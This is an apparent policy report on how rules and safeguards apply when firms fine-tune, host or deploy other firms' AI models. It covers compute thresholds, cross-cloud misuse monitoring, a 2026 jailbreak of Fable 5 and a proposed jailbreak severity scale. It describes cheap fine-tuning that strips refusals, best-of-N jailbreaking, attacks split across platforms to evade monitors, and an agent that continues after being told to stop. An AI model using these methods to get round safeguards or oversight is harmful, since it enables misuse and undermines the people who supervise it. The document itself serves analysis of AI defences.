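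Their argument about breadth is persuasive for Composer 2, which is probably a general-purpose model. It plans changes, runs commands and searches the web as well as writing code. It also began as a general-purpose model, and heavy training on code would not necessarily erase its other abilities. The Act's definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and the Commission treats a model that a firm builds into its own product as being on the market too. This weakens Cursor's best counterargument, which is that customers can use Composer 2 only inside a coding product.

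Hacker and Holweg would also treat a company as a model's provider, even without further training, if it put its own name on an unmodified GPT model. They draw an analogy with the rule for rebranded high-risk systems. The analogy has some appeal, because a firm that claims a model as its own invites customers to rely on its reputation. But it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a model's provider, because a company that only relabels a model has not developed it.

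### Changes since July 2025

The one-third rule seems to be unchanged. The European Commission's official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them July 18, 2025 and mentions no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, April 28 and July 18, but the compute test and exemptions it describes match the 2025 text, so those dates are probably mistakes.

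The AI Office has since published further answers to companies' questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office explains that duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. The mention of control helps in cases like Raptor mini, where one firm owns the original model and another directs its retraining.

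The 10^25 threshold is more likely to change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold could remove Composer 2 from the systemic-risk class, but it would not affect whether Cursor is a provider, because that depends on the ratio of its training compute to Moonshot's. The substitute figure for systemic-risk models would rise automatically, since the Commission defines it as a third of the threshold.

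### How California counts later training

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and has no one-third test. The total counted towards the threshold includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model".

The statute clearly prevents a developer from splitting its own training into parts to stay under the threshold. Its application is less clear when one firm trains a model and another trains it further. The statute could be read cumulatively, so that the second firm's total includes the original training, or more narrowly, so that "the developer" means the same firm throughout and the second firm counts only its own training.

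Under either reading, neither Composer 2 nor Composer 2.5 would make Cursor a frontier developer. Even with Moonshot's compute included, Composer 2 reaches only about 23% of California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and Composer 2.5 about 39%. Starting from Kimi K2.5, Cursor would have to add about sixteen times the base model's compute to reach the threshold.

For larger models, the readings lead to very different results:

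| Case | EU one-third test | California, cumulative reading | California, narrower reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modifier adds 2 × 10^25 to a base of 10^25 | Provider | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| A modifier adds 2 × 10^25 to a base of 9 × 10^25 | Normally not a provider | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| A bank adds 6 × 10^19 to a base of 2 × 10^26 | Normally not a provider | Possibly a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |

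In the last case, under the cumulative reading, a bank with more than $500 million in revenue could become a large frontier developer, and have to publish a safety framework, because it had fine-tuned a very large model on its own code. The word "material" may exclude a change this small, but the statute does not define the word. A court would probably look for a way to avoid this strange result, since the legislature wanted to regulate the companies that build frontier models.

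The narrower reading creates the opposite problem. A modifier could take an open-weight model trained with compute just below or even above the threshold, add almost 10^26 operations of its own and have none of a developer's duties. California's Department of Technology could address both problems in its recommendations on the definitions. New York copied the definitions, so it faces the same question.

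### What a compute test misses

Experiments support Anthropic's warning that fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards, and show that doing so takes little computation. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. Training the model on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken the safeguards, though less severely.

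In another experiment from 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained versions of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's open model, on one chip for less than $200. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests, while its general abilities stayed largely intact.

By a rough calculation, the retraining was far below the EU's one-third line. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, which works out to about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version. If $200 paid for 200 hours on a chip as fast as the A100 in one of the Commission's examples, the retraining took at most about 10^20 FLOP, around 2,600 times below the line.

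These models are now old, and the experiments show only that they stopped refusing. A weak model that answers every question about weapons may still give little useful information. A developer that fine-tunes models for its customers can also screen the customers' data and test the resulting models, and a deploying firm can put filters around a model that no longer refuses. But none of these protections depends on how much compute the modifier used. Removing refusals is also more dangerous in a more capable model, because it exposes more dangerous knowledge.

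Measuring compute can also miss gains in ability. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one and can acquire many of its abilities at much lower cost. The Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has similar capabilities, unless evidence shows otherwise.

### The case for a simple, high line

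The Commission still had good reasons to choose compute. Many firms modify models, and each has to work out whether it is a provider, so the Commission wanted a simple test. A firm can estimate its compute from its hardware records, without hiring specialists in biology or cybersecurity. Because the threshold is relative, it also treats large and small models alike. Training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model, but the threshold is higher too.

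The threshold is also high. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet it today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, since modifiers may use more compute in future. Cursor's training suggests that at least some coding companies already do.

This reasoning works well for the documentation and copyright duties. A firm that has used a third of the original compute has probably trained on a lot of new data, and the public has an interest in knowing what that data was. A bank that has trained a model on its own code has much less to report. The reasoning is weaker for severe risks, because a modifier can make a model more dangerous with very little data.

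A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues explored a more direct approach, which judges a modified model by how much its behaviour has changed and uses compute only as one proxy for that change. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide how much change makes a new model, and they recommend experiments to test how well measures such as compute predict changes in behaviour. Until someone does that work, a test based on behaviour would leave many modifiers unsure whether they were providers.

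### A hybrid test

Hacker and Holweg propose combining the two approaches. Their test for a substantial modification uses a compute threshold and "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether the change introduces new risks or amplifies existing ones. Under this test, a modifier that trained a model to produce hate speech could have a provider's duties even if the training was brief. They would use the same concept of substantial modification to decide when a modifier becomes a manufacturer under product liability law.

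The proposed review of consequences uses a method from engineering called failure mode and effects analysis. The firm lists the ways its modified model could fail, then ranks them by how severe the harm would be, how often the failure might occur and how hard it would be to detect. For example, a bank might find that its fine-tuned coding agent sometimes inserts insecure code. It would rank this above a more frequent failure that programmers notice at once.

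One proposal would divide the testing between the two firms. The original developer would test the base model under standard conditions and publish the results, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the firms keep a copy of the base model, they can also give the same prompt to both versions. If the base model refuses a request and the modified version answers it, the modification is the likely cause.

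The proposal also includes a database of models and their modifications, and simpler compliance for small firms. The proposal would catch dangerous changes that the one-third rule misses, but its review depends on judgment, presumably the modifier's own. A firm with an interest in avoiding a provider's duties might convince itself that its changes had amplified nothing, while a compute figure would be harder to dispute.

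### Which firm should the rules target?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the risks of modification. Lawmakers could regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to guard against risky modifications, or rely on softer tools such as voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

Direct regulation puts the duty on the firm that modifies the model. But modifiers are numerous and varied, so a regulator would struggle to supervise them all, and the rules could discourage useful work. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by covering only some modifiers, and Williams and colleagues suggest criteria for choosing them. They also look at precedents in other industries, including the certification of modified aircraft and the rules for generic and altered drugs.

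They expect rules on original developers to be necessary, and would reserve direct rules on modifiers for cases where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They would start with voluntary guidance. A developer that keeps the weights can limit what customers change, screen their training data and test each modified version before it is used. OpenAI could do this for models it fine-tunes for customers, and one set of controls would cover thousands of them.

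The same approach is much less effective for open weights. Moonshot cannot inspect what Cursor or anyone else does with a downloaded copy of Kimi, so a duty on Moonshot would have to apply before release. Moonshot might have to make the safeguards harder to remove, leave dangerous material out of the training data or withhold the weights. If none of these reduces the risk enough, only direct rules on modifiers can, though they would not stop a criminal who modifies the model in secret.

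For companies that operate openly, a modest direct duty would fill the largest gap. Any firm that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk could be required, before offering it to others, to repeat a standard set of refusal tests, compare the results with the original model's, and either repair the safeguards or add its own. The firm would not have to investigate weapons risks from scratch, and the tests would cost little for a firm that can already afford to train and sell such a model. The one-third rule could still determine who writes the documentation.

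## Who monitors use when the model runs on another firm's servers

A firm that deploys another firm's model without changing its weights may still hold the only record of how people use it. When Claude runs on Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic cannot search the prompts and outputs for misuse unless Amazon shares them. In June 2026, Anthropic required Amazon to share them for its strongest models. By September, Amazon was storing and reviewing the traffic itself and sharing none of it with Anthropic. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic runs Claude itself and can review the traffic it flags.

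### Why developers monitor a released model

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. Much of the evidence comes from tests before release. For the most capable models, developers also rely on catching misuse after release, and some misuse can't be detected from a single request.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 of them would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. A filter that judged each prompt alone and kept no records would block nearly all the variations without detecting that they were part of one attack.

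Anthropic also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns, which can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of business customers' credentials. A thief with a bank's credentials can send requests that look much like the bank's own.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar argument. Attackers probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts and disguise threats as routine research. OpenAI adds that, even without an attacker, an agent may keep acting after its user has told it to stop.

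Anthropic applies its monitoring rules to "Covered Models", which are models it thinks are capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists every version of Fable and Mythos up to 5.2, which Anthropic added on November 9, 2026. The rules "follow the model" onto other companies' clouds. Anthropic has dropped the clause on third-party environments from its safety policy, so this is probably its clearest public commitment about models that other firms host.

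Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic requires data to be kept for 30 days by default but has argued only for keeping it for "a meaningful period of time".

### Which safeguards travel with the model

| Safeguard | What it needs | What happens when another firm hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Only the weights | It travels with the model, unless further training removes it |
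| Filters on prompts and outputs | Software running alongside the model | The host installs them or lets the developer run them |
| Detection of patterns across requests | Access to traffic over time | Only a firm with that access can do it |
| Account bans | Control over customers' accounts | The host can ban its customers; the developer needs the host's cooperation |

Much can depend on safeguards outside the model's weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but only a small group of vetted customers can use Mythos. AWS said in its launch post for Fable 5 that harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health would go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A host that ran Fable without this routing might give every customer something close to Mythos.

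The host may also use its own filters. Microsoft adds its own filters and abuse detection to the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. All customers can adjust how strict the filters are, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn them partly or fully off. Microsoft considers requests only from customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme. The same GPT model can therefore have different protections depending on where a customer buys it.

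### Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock

Before June 2026, developers did not see what customers sent to their models on Bedrock, and many companies had chosen the service for that reason. AWS changed this for Fable 5, which it launched on June 9. According to documentation AWS published that month, the model worked only if customers selected a setting called `provider_data_share`, which allowed Amazon to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Anthropic required 30-day retention and human review, and AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

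Under the June arrangement, if a safety classifier declined a request and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, the answer was handled under the rules for Opus, so AWS neither kept it nor shared it with Anthropic. The declined request would presumably still be in the record, but a reviewer could not see how the older model had answered it.

Customers objected quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a German user who called the rule a "deal breaker". Another user handled health data and could not legally share it with Anthropic, because the user's organisation had the necessary agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rules, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

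Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher writing for Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been that it was a neutral party between companies and developers. He said customers would now have to amend their data protection contracts to list Anthropic as a firm with access to their data. He also criticised the launch, because AWS gave security teams no warning and anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account with one command.

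Farris also noticed that AWS told customers the data left Amazon's boundary, while Anthropic wrote on its support page that Bedrock data stayed in AWS. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read data held in Amazon's storage, but neither company had confirmed in writing that they did.

Anthropic responded that it needed the data to detect misuse and would not train on it without explicit permission. Only a small set of approved reviewers could read the conversations, normally after an automated system had flagged them, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. These limits are meaningful, but they did not settle whether Anthropic could lawfully receive the data at all, which was the health-data user's objection.

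The June version was available for only three days before Anthropic had AWS withdraw the model on June 12 to comply with a US export control directive.

The rule had changed by September 1, when AWS (2026) announced Fable 5.1. In its launch blog post, AWS told customers to use a setting called `aws_review`, under which Amazon keeps prompts and outputs and its own staff do the human review. The old setting still exists, but AWS now calls it "legacy" and says that choosing it shares nothing with a developer. AWS does not say in this documentation whether any customer's content reached Anthropic in June.

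AWS now keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic and uses automated tools to flag what its staff may examine. Anthropic still decides which customers can avoid this through zero data retention on Claude models.

### The exemption until December 31

Some large customers already have an exemption. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards along with Fable 5.1. The system lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Automated tools search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any warning to the customer without requiring an Anthropic employee to read the content.

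Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Many accepted the need for monitoring but wanted their own staff to do the human review, because rules often restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A customer that does its own review has to assign staff to go through the warnings, according to Help Net Security.

Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. AWS says this arrangement ends on Bedrock on December 31, 2026, after which it will store all of these customers' traffic for up to 30 days. Anthropic promised the exemption "until EFS is ready", so the two companies' terms could conflict if the system is not ready by then.

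The exemption is in tension with Anthropic's argument for retaining data. Anthropic says that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse, but that is roughly the monitoring that remains for these customers. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and usage policy still apply, and it can withdraw the exemption. A known bank using Claude internally is also less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous account. But Anthropic cited the danger of a stolen bank key as one reason for keeping data, and vetting the bank does little to prevent that theft.

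### OpenAI's models on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

OpenAI's closed models have lighter terms on Bedrock, where GPT-5.5 became generally available on June 1, 2026, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). AWS stores only traffic that a classifier flags, keeps it for up to 30 days, and does not share it with OpenAI. AWS describes automated checks but no required human review. Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention.

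Storing only flagged traffic makes it harder to catch an attacker who divides a task into harmless-looking steps. If no single step triggers the classifier, AWS has no stored prompts to connect later. OpenAI's argument about patterns across interactions applies equally to its models on Bedrock.

On Azure, Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and monitors them itself. Microsoft says prompts and outputs "are NOT available to OpenAI". When its systems detect signs of abuse, they may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review, first by automated tools and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are there too.

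Some Azure customers can have the storage and human review switched off. Automated checks may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Microsoft may ask a customer to accept human review again if the automated checks find severe or repeated abuse.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a proposed way to look for patterns without reading customers' prompts. The system examines related interactions automatically and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical paper. Until the paper came out, outsiders could not check whether the system worked as OpenAI described, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

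### Claude on Microsoft's and Google's clouds

Claude on Azure works differently from GPT on Azure. The model runs in Microsoft's data centres, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates it and processes the data. According to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety team, even when customers choose the option hosted on Azure. Anthropic therefore keeps much of the visibility it has on its own platform.

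European customers have also resisted this arrangement. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow the use of Claude through Microsoft's service. Customers objected partly to Anthropic's role and partly to the lack of a European data zone, which meant their requests might go to the United States.

Google's terms for Fable and Mythos are closer to Amazon's. Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, scans the logs with automated tools and lets authorised employees assess what the tools flag. For ordinary models, it logs prompts only after its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and customers with a Google Cloud master agreement are exempt by default.

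It is less clear whether Anthropic gets the Google data. Google's monitoring page says customers must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic's support page says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. The sharing requirement may be left over from June, since it names only the first versions of the two models. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on July 30, provides for review by Google and does not mention sharing data with Anthropic.

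| Model and service | Traffic kept by default | Who may review it | Does the developer get the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All, for up to 30 days | AWS | No |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS, by automated checks | No |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Samples selected after signs of abuse | Microsoft | No |
| Fable models on Azure | All, for at least 30 days | Anthropic | Yes |
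| Fable models on Google Cloud | All, for up to 30 days | Google | Google's and Anthropic's pages conflict |

AWS customers can also have Anthropic do the monitoring by using a second AWS service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles retained data as it does for its direct customers. Two departments of one bank could therefore use the same Fable model through AWS, with Amazon reviewing one department's prompts and Anthropic reviewing the other's.

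### Apple's models built from Gemini

Apple's agreement with Google leaves even less for anyone to monitor. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* summarises the first press reports, which described a 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model that Google had modified to run on Apple's servers. Apple would fine-tune Google's models and control the applications that used them.

In June 2026, Apple presented a more complicated system, which uses a family of models "custom-built and distilled" from Gemini models, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Some run on phones and computers. Two of the larger ones run on Apple's own servers, but the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, according to iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini*. This model powers agentic tools and handles the more complex reasoning.

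Apple extends its Private Cloud Compute system to the Google servers. All Things How lists the guarantees, which include deleting the data after each request and giving no one privileged access while the request runs. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, says Siri requests are never stored, according to The Next Web.

If these guarantees hold, neither Apple nor Google can search a month of Siri requests for a pattern of misuse. Refusal training still works, and so would filters that check each request as the server processes it. Neither company appears to have said publicly which of them is responsible for detecting misuse.

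How much this matters depends on what AFM 3 Cloud Pro can do. If it could not meaningfully help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, refusals and filters that check each request separately might be enough. If tests showed it was near a capability threshold, Apple and Google would find it harder to make a safety case, because they could not rely on the monitoring that Anthropic considers necessary for Fable.

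### What changes when the distributor monitors

Customers gain some privacy when AWS does the monitoring, mainly because they already trust AWS with their data. They do not have to add Anthropic as a vendor, and fewer companies hold their prompts. But Amazon's staff can read flagged Fable traffic, whereas AWS stores nothing for models such as Opus 4.8. AWS monitoring also does little to protect European companies from American legal demands, since Amazon is also American.

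The main drawback is that no single monitor covers every platform. Suppose an attacker divides 300 variations of a prompt equally among Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform, using ten accounts on each. Each platform's monitor covers only 100 attempts, and no company can detect the other 200 unless the companies share information. Anthropic might also ban the attacker's accounts on its own platform while those on Bedrock remain open.

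Anthropic also loses evidence. When someone finds a new way past Claude's refusals, Anthropic needs the successful prompts to improve its training and filters. If those prompts stay in Amazon's logs, Anthropic may keep shipping the same weakness to every other platform.

A distributor can see some things that a developer cannot. AWS hosts both Claude and GPT models, so in principle it could notice a customer who gets a refusal from one and takes the same request to the other. Its current rules limit this, because the Fable models are the only ones for which it keeps all traffic. AWS also knows its customers through their other business with it, which can help it distinguish a real security company from someone pretending to be one.

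Companies may also disagree about what counts as misuse. AWS enforces the developer's policies as well as its own, while Google's addendum lists two Google policies and "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". Microsoft enforces its own code of conduct and product terms for OpenAI's models on Azure. If a consultant asks a model for a working attack on a client's server, one reviewer might see routine security testing and another a violation. On Bedrock, an AWS employee would judge such a request to Claude, and Anthropic would not see it.

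Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer is the first to assess a warning. This works well against an outsider with a stolen key, because the customer and Anthropic both want to stop the thief. It works much less well if the customer itself is misusing the model, or if the person misusing it is on the team that receives the warnings. Anthropic keeps its enforcement powers, but it has not made clear how much it would learn about a warning that the customer ignored.

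Distributors could give developers some of the information they lose without handing over customers' prompts. OpenAI's design already reduces a suspected problem to a category and a severity. AWS could send Anthropic the same kind of information about Claude, along with a general description of any new technique for defeating Claude's safeguards. Anthropic could then look for the technique on its own platform and warn Google. AWS describes no such exchange in its public documentation, though the two companies may have agreed to one privately.

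## What happens when a deploying firm finds a flaw in the developer's safeguards

A distributor can test a closed model it sells, but it needs the developer to fix any flaw it finds in the safeguards. Amazon found such a flaw in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The US government heard about it two days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone a day later. The companies and the government had no agreed procedure for deciding whom Amazon should warn first, and no common way to measure how serious the flaw was.

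### From launch to suspension

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a less restricted counterpart, for partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, testers from the company, the US and British governments and outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

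Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the flaw. Sources familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026) that he mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports instead that Amazon called officials that night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

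On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no explanation of the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m.

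On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which according to Fortune (2026) consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic built a new filter.

### Whom Amazon told first

Fortune reported on June 18 that Amazon had promptly notified Anthropic before Jassy spoke to the White House. Three days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that it was unclear when Amazon first made contact. If Amazon found the flaw after the launch, Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the government knew.

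On June 12, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive. So Anthropic apparently had Amazon's findings by then, but was not certain that the directive was based on them.

Amazon sells Claude, trains its own models and has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire. A suspension would hurt Amazon's sales and its investment, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to damage Anthropic, but its motives remain unclear.

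### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic considered the flaw minor. When it gave other models the same task, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of these vulnerabilities. Anthropic sets its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it concluded that Amazon's technique had bypassed only that margin.

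Government officials disagreed. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to act, according to Fortune (2026).

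Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders need a model to answer. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but her judgment is consistent with the test results.

Those results are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that they could not have got elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker might have got by using the same technique on harder targets, because the model behind Fable's filters was far more capable than the models Anthropic compared it with. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The government may have believed otherwise, but it gave no specifics in its letter.

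### Why the repair had to come from Anthropic

AWS could have stopped selling Fable or put its own filter in front of the model on Bedrock. Neither step would have protected anyone using the model through Google Cloud or Anthropic's own service, and AWS could not retrain the model.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by training a new classifier, which it says stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A bank whose programmers use Fable through Bedrock has to accept the extra blocking, and so does AWS, though neither decided how strict the classifier should be.

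After Amazon found the flaw, its testers worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections, according to AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic restored Fable on its own services first, on July 1, and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". How long a customer waited could depend on which company it bought the model from.

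### Who can withdraw a model

| Who acts | What it can withdraw | What it may be unable to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model on its own service, and on distributors' services with their cooperation | Copies on disconnected hardware; published weights |
| Distributor | The model on its own service | The same model on other companies' services |
| Government | The model on any service whose operator it can order to stop | Operators outside its jurisdiction; private copies of published weights |

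The June directive went to one company, but customers of every distributor lost the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and says that developers and their customers now need to consider whether to check the nationality of AI users. Those checks would be hard to divide between firms. Anthropic does not know who uses Claude on Bedrock, and AWS may know only that the customer is a bank, so the bank would have to check its own programmers.

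Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. The White House's June 2 executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing. But an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

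None of these powers works well on published weights. A downloaded copy runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off or force its owner to install a safer version. An order to the companies that host the model would not affect downloaded copies either. So while Fable was suspended for everyone, an attacker could still have used a Kimi model to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

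### A shared severity scale

When Anthropic brought Fable back, it proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

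The early draft that Anthropic published has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. A grader scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
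- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, graders stop and rate the finding CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if the developer has no quick fix or if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

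Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of flaws as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. AWS welcomed these "commitments and SLAs" (service-level agreements), but Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for confirming a report or finishing a repair.

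The draft would probably have supported Anthropic's view of the June case. If widely available models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the flaw would be rated CJS-0. The government would have had to show that the technique could do more than the report demonstrated.

This comparison with existing tools is sensible for deciding which flaw to fix first. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner can detect the vulnerability. However, a jailbreak's score also falls whenever a competitor releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, even if attackers can now do more harm overall.

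### Scoring an invented flaw

Suppose testers at Google Cloud find a way to make a hosted model identify one common type of flaw in web software. The model finds some flaws that free scanners miss. The technique works on many websites and usually succeeds by the second try, but the attacker still has to write the attack. The testers tell only the developer. If each criterion runs from 0 to 4, a grader might score the finding like this:

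| Criterion | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Helps beginners considerably and experts slightly | 2 |
| Breadth | Many targets, but one type of flaw | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | Reliable prompting, but the attacker must build the attack | 2 |
| Discoverability | A trusted reporter is keeping the technique confidential | 0 |
| Total | | 6 |

If someone then posts the technique online, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 10. Many more people can misuse the model, although its capabilities haven't changed.

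The scores depend heavily on judgment. An expert who thought the scanners would soon catch up might give the capability gain a 1, and Google and the developer could easily disagree about that score. The draft gives them common terms for discussing the disagreement but does not name an independent body to settle it.

### From draft to industry proposal

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. This is the same scale, or something close to it, but it now involves OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named among the drafters. The proposal does not oblige any member to grade a flaw in a particular way or to repair it by a particular date.

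Anthropic has made more changes to how it receives reports. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing. In its announcement, Anthropic made no similar promise to the cloud companies that sell Claude, although its contracts with them might include one.

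### What ordinary software has that AI lacks

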